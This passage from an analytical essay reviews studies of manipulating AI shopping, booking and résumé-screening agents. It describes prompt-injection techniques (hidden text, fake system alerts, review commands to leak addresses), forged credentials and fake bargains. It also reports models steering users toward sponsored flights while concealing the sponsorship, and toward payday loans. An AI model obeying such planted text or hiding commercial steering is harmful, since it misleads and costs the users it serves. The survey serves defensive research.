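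ToolHijacker's attacker is not allowed to read rival entries. This makes the attack's success more impressive, but it is unrealistic for a public tool library, where a publisher can usually look up competing tools. A defence tested only on this attack could also look stronger than it is, because the test would never include false claims about rivals. *ToolFlood* (2026) objects that the attack assumes honest tools stay on a fixed-length shortlist, when an attacker might keep the agent from seeing them at all. It adds that success can fall when the attacker practises on a different model from the one it attacks. That drop is not inevitable, since Shi and colleagues report a 96% success rate on one benchmark after practising on Llama 3.3 70B and attacking GPT-4o.

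Timing gets little attention in these threat models. Shi and colleagues mention research in which a malicious tool changes its description after an agent has approved it. A hotel could similarly submit an honest description for review and edit it afterwards. If a platform checks listings only at registration, its threat model should therefore assume that an attacker can edit them later.

### When the operator is the adversary

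All five threat models treat the platform as a victim or a defender. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a platform with a reason to steer the user. In the study, 23 models each acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, encouraged the model to favour three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random for each trial. The wording was a suggestion, so a model could put the user first without disobeying.

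The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model saw two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $699. If both meet the user's needs equally, a user who takes the sponsored flight loses the difference in price under the utility formula used earlier, about $750 on average.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to users with jobs such as neurosurgeon or consulting partner, and 48.6% of the time to users with jobs such as warehouse or fast-food worker. Only eight models recommended it to the poorer users more than half the time. Two rewordings of the suggestion made no significant difference.

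In another test, the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time, and when they did, they concealed the sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, so a filter for lies would have caught nothing. The researchers also asked some models to promote two payday lenders if this was necessary for the user's benefit. When users were short of money, every model except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended such a loan in more than 60% of trials.

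To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission and fitted this equation:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient α measures a general leaning towards the sponsor, β is the weight on the user's extra cost relative to wealth, and γ is the weight on the site's commission. An extra $750 is 150% of the wealth of a user with $500, but under 0.4% for a user with $200,000.

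Most models responded to the user's cost, and less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the paying airline by no more than 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model favoured an airline that paid 1% nearly as much as one that paid 20%, so it was not carefully maximising the site's income.

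Maier and colleagues also reran the main experiment on ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and two OpenAI models, which did so in 53.0%. Two Qwen models released in 2026 reached 81% and 73%, so the problem persisted after 2025. The exact rates are less reliable than the overall finding, because the rate for the open-weight models was 47%, 65% or 71% on the same replies, depending on which model classified them.

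When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the two averages fell to 1.0% and zero. The table probably explains less of this drop than the paper's title implies, because the request also tells the model to decide by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered the averages to 2.4% and 6.5%. The users in the original test never said that they wanted a cheap flight. Both studies also offered only two flights that differed mainly in price, so they don't show how much an operator's suggestion would influence a choice among many options with real trade-offs.

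### Security threat or conflict of interest?

If the purpose of a threat model is to protect the user's choice, there is a strong case for treating the operator as an attacker. The operator reads the user's messages, writes the system prompt, controls the candidate set and is present for every request. No stranger has this much access; hotel C, for example, controls only one paragraph. Maier and colleagues attribute the effect of the sponsorship line to the system prompt's privileged position, so the rule meant to keep strangers out also gives the operator its influence.

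The opposing view is that the operator should not count as an attacker, because security concerns unauthorised influence and the operator is authorised. Shops, too, display profitable goods where customers will see them. Wu and colleagues themselves describe a conflict of interest and turn to consumer protection law, in particular the US Federal Trade Commission's rules against deception. A practical objection is that an operator could delete the cheaper flight from the list or rewrite the model's answer before the user sees it, and no defence inside the agent can prevent that. Including such an attacker in the threat model would therefore not help developers decide what to build.

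Many operators rent their model from a developer, who can influence how it treats their requests, and this weakens the practical objection. Under the same prompt as the other models, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the payday lenders in at most 1% of trials. A user can also bring their own agent, which makes the booking site just another third party. Instructions alone are a less dependable remedy. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than they had without that instruction.

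The argument from authorisation is better, but it leaves out whose authorisation counts. The user let the site run an assistant, but hardly agreed to a hidden preference that costs $750. If the site disclosed the sponsorship and the user still accepted the advice, there would be little reason to treat it as a security problem. The payday loan would remain a concern, because a desperate user may accept a disclosed recommendation and still be harmed.

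Whether the operator is classified as an attacker should therefore depend on who is writing the threat model. A booking site that assesses its own agent gains little by listing itself as an attacker, although it should list an employee who edits the system prompt without permission. The site needs a disclosure rule for its own commercial preferences. A user, a regulator or a model developer should list the operator and fill in its tuple as they would for any other attacker. For the hotel request, they would also have to find out whether the site earns more from C than from A, which neither hotel's listing is likely to show.

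## Instructions hidden in listings and job applications

Suppose the owner of hotel C adds a line to C's description telling any AI that reads it to recommend C. The line's effect depends on how the agent's software handles the description and how the model responds to a command that came from neither the user nor the operator.

### How the command reaches the model

The agent's software extracts text from the listing. A web page or PDF often contains text that readers can't see, such as code comments, metadata, or words in the same colour as the background. A simple extractor collects this text too. The software then adds everything it extracted to the prompt, and in the simplest design, nothing marks where the operator's words end and hotel C's begin.

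The model's developers trained it to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and C's line is one. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) states that an injection succeeds only if some of the untrusted text ends up in the part of the prompt that the model obeys. White lettering and tiny fonts are only ways to get the text there without a person seeing it.

A web-browsing agent repeats this process on every page. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds each page to a running history, which also contains the user's request, and chooses its next action based on the whole history. A command in a review on the second page can therefore still affect the payment on the sixth.

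The term "hidden prompt injection" combines concealment with instruction, and usually implies an effect as well. Text is concealed if a person looking at the page would not see it, and it is an instruction if it tells the model to do something. Only a comparison of outcomes with and without the text can establish an effect. If C's owner hides the word "quiet" forty times in white type, the text is concealed but gives no instruction. A guest review in ordinary black type that tells AI assistants to book elsewhere is an instruction that anyone can read. The agent may book hotel A in both cases.

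### The experiments of 2024

Nestaas and colleagues made the first measurements on commercial products. They put an instruction on a page about an invented camera and asked Bing Copilot to choose between that camera and a similar rival. Bing recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the rival. The attack worked by making Bing recommend the rival less often, since Bing had recommended both cameras every time before the attack. If it still recommended the attacker's camera every time, it must have recommended the rival about 40% of the time.

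GPT-4 and Claude 3 were up to 7.2 times as likely to select an attacking plugin as a comparable competitor. In some cases, the attack raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%, which is better evidence because it compares the same plugin with and without the attack. Some of the attacks used wild exaggeration instead of an instruction, so these figures don't measure only obedience to instructions.

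The instruction could work from a page unrelated to the product it promoted. Nestaas and colleagues invented a newspaper and planted a command on an unrelated page telling Bing to cite only that newspaper. This worked at most 25% of the time, and most often when the page with the command came last in the search results. In 80% of the successes, Bing didn't mention that page, so a user could not have traced the answer to the command.

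The researchers also tested ordinary searches that didn't direct the engine to their own website. They added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that it was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Both Bing and Perplexity repeated the claim and often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, although it was the top search result. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building more protection. The products have changed since, so these rates describe earlier versions. When several sellers attacked at once, even the attackers lost recommendations.

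### Shopping agents on later models

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents built on newer models still obey such commands. Their benchmark, StakeBench, runs in a working mock store where an agent can search, read reviews, pay and manage orders. The attacker can write only what a seller or reviewer could. The indirect attacks put a command in a product review and leave the user's request unchanged. One review is written as a delivery alert, with a request to post the customer's address publicly.

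The researchers wrote 13 such attacks and adapted each to 12 product categories. They tested two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action. They used GPT-5 to judge each run, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on about 91% of the runs the annotators checked.

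The attacks succeeded in 54% of runs on average. NanoBrowser had both the lowest rate, 41.7% with GPT-5, and the highest, 68.6% with Gemini. BrowserUse had a rate of 53% to 54% with either model. Switching models therefore changed the rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but only about one point in BrowserUse, so testing the model alone would not have predicted how safe the agent was. Both models date from 2025, and the rates may not hold for their successors.

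Wang and colleagues also sorted the attacks by who is harmed. They separately recorded how often the attacks disrupted the agent's work on the user's own task.

| Party harmed | Attack succeeded, NanoBrowser | Attack succeeded, BrowserUse | Task disrupted, NanoBrowser | Task disrupted, BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5% | 50.5% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Seller | 60.0% | 56.7% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
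| Platform | 48.2% | 46.1% | 34.6% | 35.4% |

Attacks on users include unwanted purchases, altered orders and leaks of personal data. Attacks on sellers include cancelled purchases, bad ratings, biased product assessments and duplicate orders. The platform's row is an average over four kinds of harm. Most of these occur in the same runs as harm to a user or seller, so the row can't be added to the others.

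The rows also depend on whom StakeBench counts as harmed. When a command diverts a purchase from one product to another, StakeBench records harm to the user, though the seller can lose too, as the owner of A loses a booking in the hotel example. The higher rate for sellers therefore doesn't mean that they suffer more from manipulated choices, because the most direct form of manipulated choice is counted in the users' row.

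The most worrying result for a choosing agent is that, in one test, hidden commands succeeded more often when the attacker's goal resembled the user's. Commands promoting the kind of product the user wanted succeeded in 70.8% of BrowserUse runs and 79.2% of NanoBrowser runs. For products from another category, the rates fell to 30.6% and 27.8%. A command to book hotel C resembles the more successful attacks because the agent is already looking for a hotel to book. Attacks promoting a similar product disrupted the user's task in only about a tenth of runs, so most users would see what looked like an ordinary completed purchase.

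Some of the user requests written by Wang and colleagues allowed the agent to buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. An agent that switches products on a reviewer's advice is then partly doing what the user asked, and its mistake is to believe the reviewer. Some of the attacks counted as successful may therefore reflect gullibility more than obedience to a stranger. Stricter requests would have separated the two more clearly, but real users do ask agents to read the reviews.

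Wang and colleagues also started BrowserUse at different points in the task. The attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent had to do the whole task and 97.2% when it started at the planted review. Most of the gap seems to come from runs in which the agent went wrong before it reached the review. If so, an agent that becomes better at shopping will meet more attacks, and the measured attack success rate could rise even if the model is no more likely to follow planted instructions.

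One attack used a negative review to make the agent cancel a purchase. When the review had a high star rating that contradicted its text, the attack's success rate fell from 55.6% to 19.4% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.1% with Gemini. GPT-5's apparent sensitivity to the mismatch gives little protection, since an attacker who writes the review can also give it a matching low rating.

### What applicants actually hide

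All these attacks came from researchers. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies job applicants, who have something to gain from an attack. It examines 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and go back to July 2019.

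Their detector first applies simple rules to each piece of text in the PDF, flagging, for example, type smaller than 4 points or lettering almost the same colour as its background. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and judges whether each is an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. The second step is needed because honest résumés also contain invisible text, such as decorative lettering and fragments left by file converters.

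The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second. Zhang and colleagues call the total of about 1% a conservative lower bound, but false alarms make that uncertain. They estimate from manual checks that 86.1% of the flagged résumés were real cases, so about a seventh were false alarms. The number of cases the detector missed is unknown. The researchers inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found no hidden text. If 3% of those 61,151 résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. That 3% would be over 1,800 résumés, more than twice the 793 that the detector flagged in the same group. The data are therefore consistent with a true rate of 1% or one several times higher.

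The rate rose and then fell. In the employers' systems, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching system, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits their figures only if the period includes the jump in 2024. The estimated monthly number of such résumés in the matching system kept growing, however, because more people applied.

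They suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump and that fear of being caught caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The earlier figures are more informative because they show that applicants were hiding text in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen résumés. Those applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches.

### When hidden text gives no instruction

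Among the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the first set and 95.7% in the second contained no explicit instruction. The hidden text was most often a list of skills. In other résumés, it was invented work experience, extra qualifications, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as a kind of prompt injection.

Prompt injection here means text that the model treats as an instruction, and most of these cases do not qualify. If we count only explicit instructions, the rate falls from about one résumé in a hundred to roughly one in 900 in the matching system and one in 2,500 in the employers' systems. The study doesn't count instructions left in plain view, because its detector finds only hidden text.

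One argument for the broader definition is that in either version the applicant hides text from people but leaves it readable by a machine in order to change the machine's decision, and an employer would object to both. But a defence has to act on some property of the text. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors. PromptGuard and PromptArmor, which look for instructions, caught 5% and 7% of the confirmed cases. DataSentinel caught 87% but also flagged more than 90% of the honest résumés, which makes it useless in practice. An employer who read that 1% of résumés contain prompt injections and installed PromptGuard or PromptArmor would miss nearly all of them.

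Keeping the narrow definition and treating concealment separately is clearer. Hidden text that claims experience the applicant never had is a premise attack, because it contains a false claim but no instruction. Hidden text that lists skills the applicant really has is harder to classify, because it is true and contains no instruction. An applicant might add it in good faith, fearing that a crude filter will reject a résumé that lacks one exact word. The problem is that the recruiter and the software receive different text, so the recruiter can't check what the software relied on. A threat model can prohibit that difference without deciding whether each hidden word is true.

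The study also does not show that any of this text worked. The résumés came without records of who was interviewed or hired, and the researchers chose not to test the attacks on live systems. The 1% figure therefore measures how often text was hidden, not how often it changed a decision.

### What works on a résumé screener

In the December 2025 paper *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings. They asked models to label each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and counted an attack as successful if the label rose after they added hidden text.

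They compared four kinds of text: a short instruction to treat the candidate as a strong match, repeated keywords from the job posting, an invented job with the required skills, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. They placed each kind at the start of the "About" section, at the end of that section, in fields such as the candidate's name and location, and at the end of the résumé. The table gives success rates for six of the twelve model configurations, averaged over the four positions. "Minimal" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

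| Model | Instruction | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

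The newer models were not reliably safer. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did far worse than the older GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5 mini with high reasoning was among the most resistant. Mu and colleagues speculate that the worse results come from OpenAI's newer safety training, which is based on whether an output is harmful, because a favourable label looks harmless. This explanation does not account for why GPT-5 mini did much better when it reasoned for longer.

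The rates in the two minimal rows are also suspiciously uniform. Repeated keywords barely affected the other models but raised the label in more than 80% of cases for these two. Perhaps these models raise the label when almost any relevant text is added, or give erratic labels to begin with. None of the four kinds of added text was a harmless control, so we can't tell how much of those rates is due to the content of the attacks.

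The false notice about relaxed requirements was the most effective attack on most models, but the false claim may not be the reason. Mu and colleagues' text also included several commands to treat every applicant as a strong match, and it was much longer than the plain instruction. Either difference could explain the high rates.

The position of the hidden instructions had a less consistent effect. The name and location fields were the most vulnerable place for six of the twelve configurations, and the end of the résumé was the most vulnerable for four. The end of the "About" section was the safest for nine. An operator who removes hidden instructions only from the body of a résumé would leave one of the most vulnerable places, the name and location fields, unprotected.

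Recruiters disagree about candidates, so a higher label is not necessarily wrong. Mu and colleagues therefore had three people with hiring experience label 61 pairs, and looked at the 19 that all three rejected. The models rated 5.3% of these candidates as potential or strong matches without an attack and 42.2% with one. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, but the attack most clearly made the decision worse in these cases. The benchmark doesn't show who would get the job, because the models labelled each candidate separately rather than choosing among them.

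Hidden keywords were the least effective attack on ten of the twelve configurations, although real applicants use hidden skills most often. Applicants may be mistaken about what works. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation: many hiring systems sort a résumé into fields and match keywords before a language model judges anything. The benchmark has no such stage, so its low success rates for keywords don't show that the trick fails with real employers.

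Mu and colleagues also tried telling the model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat. This lowered attack success by an average of 10.1 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of honest candidates the model accepted from 46.2% to 33.7%. Training the model to spot foreign instructions worked somewhat better, and reduced acceptance to 35.9%. The warning is a bad choice for an employer who receives one manipulated résumé in a hundred, because it makes the model suspicious of every candidate.

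### Keeping the résumé out of the instructions

An obvious defense is to keep untrusted text out of the part of the prompt that the model obeys. Barach's ResumeShield does this by putting markers around the applicant's text. The operator's instructions state that everything between the markers is material to assess and never a command. The software also deletes any copy of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't end the marked section early and add text that looks like the operator's instructions.

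The text passes through three filters before it reaches the fence. The first keeps only what a browser would display. The second removes invisible characters and replaces non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones. The third removes phrases that resemble known instructions.

Barach tested the system on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained an instruction. He used nine techniques to deliver it:

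- text in the background colour
- text at font size zero
- hidden page elements
- text positioned off the page
- comments in the page's code
- document metadata
- zero-width characters
- lookalike letters from other alphabets
- a plain visible note

Only the first eight hide anything. Half of the instructions used well-known wording, and the other half came from a simulated adaptive attacker who had read the filter's list of phrases and reworded the command to avoid them.

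| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removing known phrases only | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters, no fence | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

The zeros are much weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment used no language model. Barach used a simple program as the screener and wrote it to obey commands outside the fence and ignore commands inside it, so the fence could not fail. He acknowledges this and expects a real model to ignore only some of the commands inside the fence, but he maintains that separation will still work better than filtering. That ranking also depends on how he wrote the screener, though. If a real model obeyed a quarter of the commands inside the fence, the fence alone would do worse than the three filters together. The experiment does establish that the software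 assembles the prompt as intended.

ResumeShield's detector, which flags suspicious documents for a person to review, found 68 of the 72 instructions and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés. All four misses were reworded instructions in visible text. Barach argues that an attacker can avoid the phrase list by rewording the instruction, but that hiding the text is itself a warning sign. To escape both checks, the attacker has to leave the instruction where a recruiter may read it, which would be embarrassing and would probably get the application rejected.

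This dilemma depends on a person opening the document. It deters job applicants, at least those who are shortlisted, but is a much weaker deterrent in shopping. The commands in StakeBench were in ordinary visible reviews, and nobody reads all 3,000 reviews of a hotel before an agent does. An anonymous reviewer also has little to lose if somebody notices the command.

For the attacks that applicants are known to use, the filter that drops invisible text probably matters more than the fence, although Barach treats the fence as the main protection and the filters as a supplement. Over 90% of what Zhang and colleagues found in résumés was hidden information with no command in it. A fence lets such information through to be assessed like the rest of the résumé, while the filter would remove it. ResumeShield's first version can't yet apply this filter to PDFs, the format in which Zhang and colleagues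 found their cases.

A fence is also less effective against advice than against commands. If a review tells the agent to ignore its instructions, the model has a clear reason to disregard it. But a review that recommends hotel C to anyone who wants quiet is the kind of material the agent was sent to read. The fence marks it as such, which gives the model no clear reason to disregard it.

No arrangement of the prompt can protect against false claims in visible text. An applicant with two years of Python experience can write "ten years" in ordinary black type. The filters keep the claim because a browser would display it and it contains no command, and the fence presents it to the model as evidence about the candidate. Barach excludes visible false claims from his threat model because catching them requires someone to check the facts.

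## Forged credentials, ratings and pictures

An applicant with two years of Python experience can claim ten because a screening model can't watch them program. An agent choosing among hotels, candles or contractors must also rely on a record of each option, and that record is often short. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* describes a 2026 test in which three Claude models each chose one of 20 products from the catalogue of Shopify, which provides online shops for merchants. The models received only each product's title, shop, price, star rating, number of reviews, a one-line summary and three features, so a false value in any of those fields would have been part of their only evidence.

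If hotel C falsely calls its rooms quiet, the model can detect the lie only from conflicting information in its context, such as a guest's complaint about traffic or a map that shows a main road, and a careful forger avoids such conflicts.

Trusting what a listing says is usually sensible, because most highly rated products do please their buyers. A Columbia Business School article on the badge experiments by Allouah and colleagues compares the agents with human shoppers, who also give weight to apparent endorsements and less weight to advertisements. An agent that ignored every rating and award would be immune to forged ones, but it would choose worse whenever they were genuine.

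### Invented awards in a simulated market

Bansal and colleagues tested false credentials in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market run between language models. Each customer has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent that has information on its prices and amenities. The assistant searches for businesses, receives their names and descriptions, and writes to some of them. Their service agents can answer questions and send priced offers. The assistant completes the purchase by paying for one of the offers.

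The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. They built one market for Mexican restaurants and one for contractors, and the larger version of each had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price.

To test manipulation, the researchers wrote six versions of a business's description. One was an honest control, and the other five each used a different tactic:

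- **Authority:** invented awards, certifications and health ratings
- **Popularity:** a made-up number of satisfied customers, a false first place in the city and invented praise
- **Fear:** warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants
- **Basic injection:** text that imitates a system instruction and tells agents to choose this business
- **Strong injection:** a fake emergency alert that tells agents to avoid the competitors, with false reports of closures and criminal investigations

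Only the first two consist purely of false claims about the attacker's own option. The researchers counted how many of the three possible payments went to the manipulating business.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave it fewer than one payment on average. Their payments also stayed fairly stable across most versions of the description, which is better evidence of resistance than the low averages. Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker against the strong injection in the restaurant market, where it gave an average of 1.6 payments.

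Three other models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. The injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulating business. The softer tactics also increased payments to that business, and invented awards and popularity worked particularly well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. A low attack success rate can reflect incompetence, as with a seventh model, Qwen3-14B, which sent the manipulator very little money only because it seldom managed to pay anybody.

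All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors. The results show which models were weak at the time, but they are poor evidence about agents deployed now.

The stronger models also passed an easier test than resisting hotel C's claim to be quiet. Each assistant was told to find a business with the right items and amenities at the lowest price. Awards are irrelevant to these criteria, so an agent following its instructions would ignore an award without having to doubt it. It couldn't ignore C's claim, which bears directly on what the user asked for. None of the five tactics falsified a dish, a price or an amenity, so Sonnet 4.5's near-immunity may not extend to lies of that kind.

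### The first offer and the longer list

A model that resists false claims may still choose carelessly among offers. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o showed the strongest preference for the first offer to arrive, and in some conditions they accepted it every time. Second and third offers were often chosen between 0% and 7% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents took the first acceptable offer without really comparing it with the others.

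The reported advantage of answering first, 10 to 30 times, is too high for GPT-4.1, the least biased model. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. Even at that ratio, most hotels would gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better room.

Longer lists of search results worsened outcomes. When the researchers gave each assistant only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total utility for customers. When the assistants had to search for themselves, they still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities. But in the larger restaurant market, as the number of results rose towards 100, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with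 minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result.

Most models wrote to only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this did not improve its choices. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may then arrive first. This is plausible. Suppose a user wants a quiet hotel, and only three of 20 hotels are quiet. If all 20 are equally quick to answer, an agent that writes to all of them gets its first offer from a quiet hotel only 15% of the time, while an agent that writes only to the three quiet ones always does.

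These experiments included no attacks, but they suggest that an attacker could combine two weaknesses. The assistant reads descriptions before it decides whom to contact, so hotel C could use a false description to get the assistant to write to it, then reply quickly to get the booking. Bansal and colleagues did not test this combination, but each step takes little effort.

### Claims that no person would believe

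Bansal and some of his co-authors later asked whether their hand-written tactics had missed anything. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues) reduces the market to one buyer and one seller, who bargain over coffee beans for five turns. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so both gain from any price in between. The attacker is the buyer and the agent under test is the seller, the reverse of the hotel example.

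To produce bargaining tactics that a human tester would not think of, the researchers gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked it to draw about 12 tactics from each. The subjects ranged from negotiation to Soviet history and the mathematics of neural networks. Many of the roughly 30,000 tactics rest on an absurd false claim. In one, the buyer cites an invented international convention that limits the price of coffee beans. In another, the buyer says its payment program is mathematically unable to pay more than $3.

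When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without these tactics, neither side made a deal that left it worse off than walking away. When the buyer used the tactics, GPT-5 as seller took a loss in 0.5% of interactions. The rate was 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B.

Huang and colleagues say that the strategies "consistently compromised even frontier models", which is hard to reconcile with one loss in 200. They report a run without the tactics only for GPT-5, so Gemini's 0.2% might not be due to the tactics at all. But the rates are averages over a huge pool of tactics that nobody had selected for quality, and an attacker needs only one that works repeatedly. The risk is far greater than 0.5% suggests if the losses came from a few reliable tactics, but not if they were scattered at random. The published rates don't show which happened.

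The measure also overlooks expensive mistakes that still leave the seller with a profit. Suppose the seller would normally sell five beans at $6 each and gain $10. A strange story persuades it to sell six at $4.50 each, so it gains only $3. The researchers would not record the missing $7 as a loss because the price is still above the seller's break-even price of $4. Counting only deals that are worse than walking away therefore underestimates how often the tactics worked.

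Huang and colleagues propose that models resist familiar tricks because those tricks appear in their training data, but that a helpful model has no learned response to a bizarre claim and goes along with it. The models they tested did resist standard bargaining moves and appeals to authority. The researchers also cite a case in which *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded an AI running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals that lost money, partly by showing it fabricated official documents. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that newer models should do well against an old retail trick, the bargain that is too good to be true.

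### The fake bargain

On 14 and 15 November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks had nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shop for Christmas presents. His own account, which Search Engine Journal republished, describes sets of ten invented listings for each of six presents, such as a scented candle and an air fryer. The listings were in the data format that Shopify uses to send products to AI shopping agents. Each model could search the listings, ask the user a question and buy.

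Eight of the ten listings differed from one another in a single respect, such as a higher rating, more reviews, a lower price, an award or a full refund. The ninth contained a hidden instruction for AI systems to choose it. The tenth was the fake deal, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price between a fifth and a quarter of the others'. The fake candle, for example, cost $6 and had 39,000 reviews, while the rest cost $24 to $40.

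The models made 6,156 simulated purchases. The fake was an option in 3,240 of them, and the models bought it in 1,202 of those, or 37%. The news site iXBT identifies the best and worst performers as version 5.5 of Claude Opus and Claude Haiku (*ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев*, 2026).

| Model | Bought the fake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 360 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57 of 360 | 16% |
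| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80 of 360 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 140 of 360 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 152 of 359 | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 172 of 360 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 179 of 360 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | 206 of 360 | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 of 360 | 60% |

Within each company, the most capable model did best, but the developer didn't predict how well a model would do, since Anthropic's models took both first place and the last two places. Manić guesses that something in Anthropic's training makes Opus look for this kind of deal, but admits he doesn't know.

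In the trials without the fake, the models chose the listing with 4.9 stars 78% of the time and the one with a lower price 16% of the time. The fake had a higher rating and a lower price than the 4.9-star listing, so it should have won at least 78% of its trials if the models had simply followed the highest rating. It won 37%, so the models had some ability to recognise an implausible offer, but most of them did not apply it reliably.

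The user's wording made a large difference. Every request set a budget, and the models bought the fake 19% of the time when the user expressed no other preference. This rose to 40% when the user asked for the very best present and to 53% when the user asked for the best value. A request for value directs the agent to the price and the rating, the two fields the forger controls. Telling users to avoid such a reasonable request would be a poor defence.

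List position mattered too. The models bought the fake in 65% of trials when it came first and in 34% when it came anywhere else. Manić rotated the order so that each listing came first equally often, so the overall rate of 37% is an average across positions. A forger who could also secure first place would succeed much more often.

In 315 cases, a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of these (43%) it bought the fake anyway. That is slightly above the rate for all trials, so a stated doubt was no sign that the model would hold back. The comparison is rough because some models don't show their reasoning. Before buying the fake air fryer, Claude Sonnet wrote that the low price could be a trap but that nothing in the data pointed to one. The forger had supplied all the data about that shop, so the lack of a warning was not evidence that the deal was safe.

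The models could have asked the user whether to trust the deal, but all ten questions they asked in the doubtful cases were about the size of the slippers. Manić compares this with a Stanford test of chatbots on same-day news, in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged a planted false detail 78% of the time but answered correctly only 46% of the time. An operator who wants the model's doubts to affect what it buys probably has to add a rule to the agent's software that stops a purchase when the model expresses suspicion. Such a rule would have stopped at most 137 of the 1,202 bad purchases, since the model voiced no doubt before the others.

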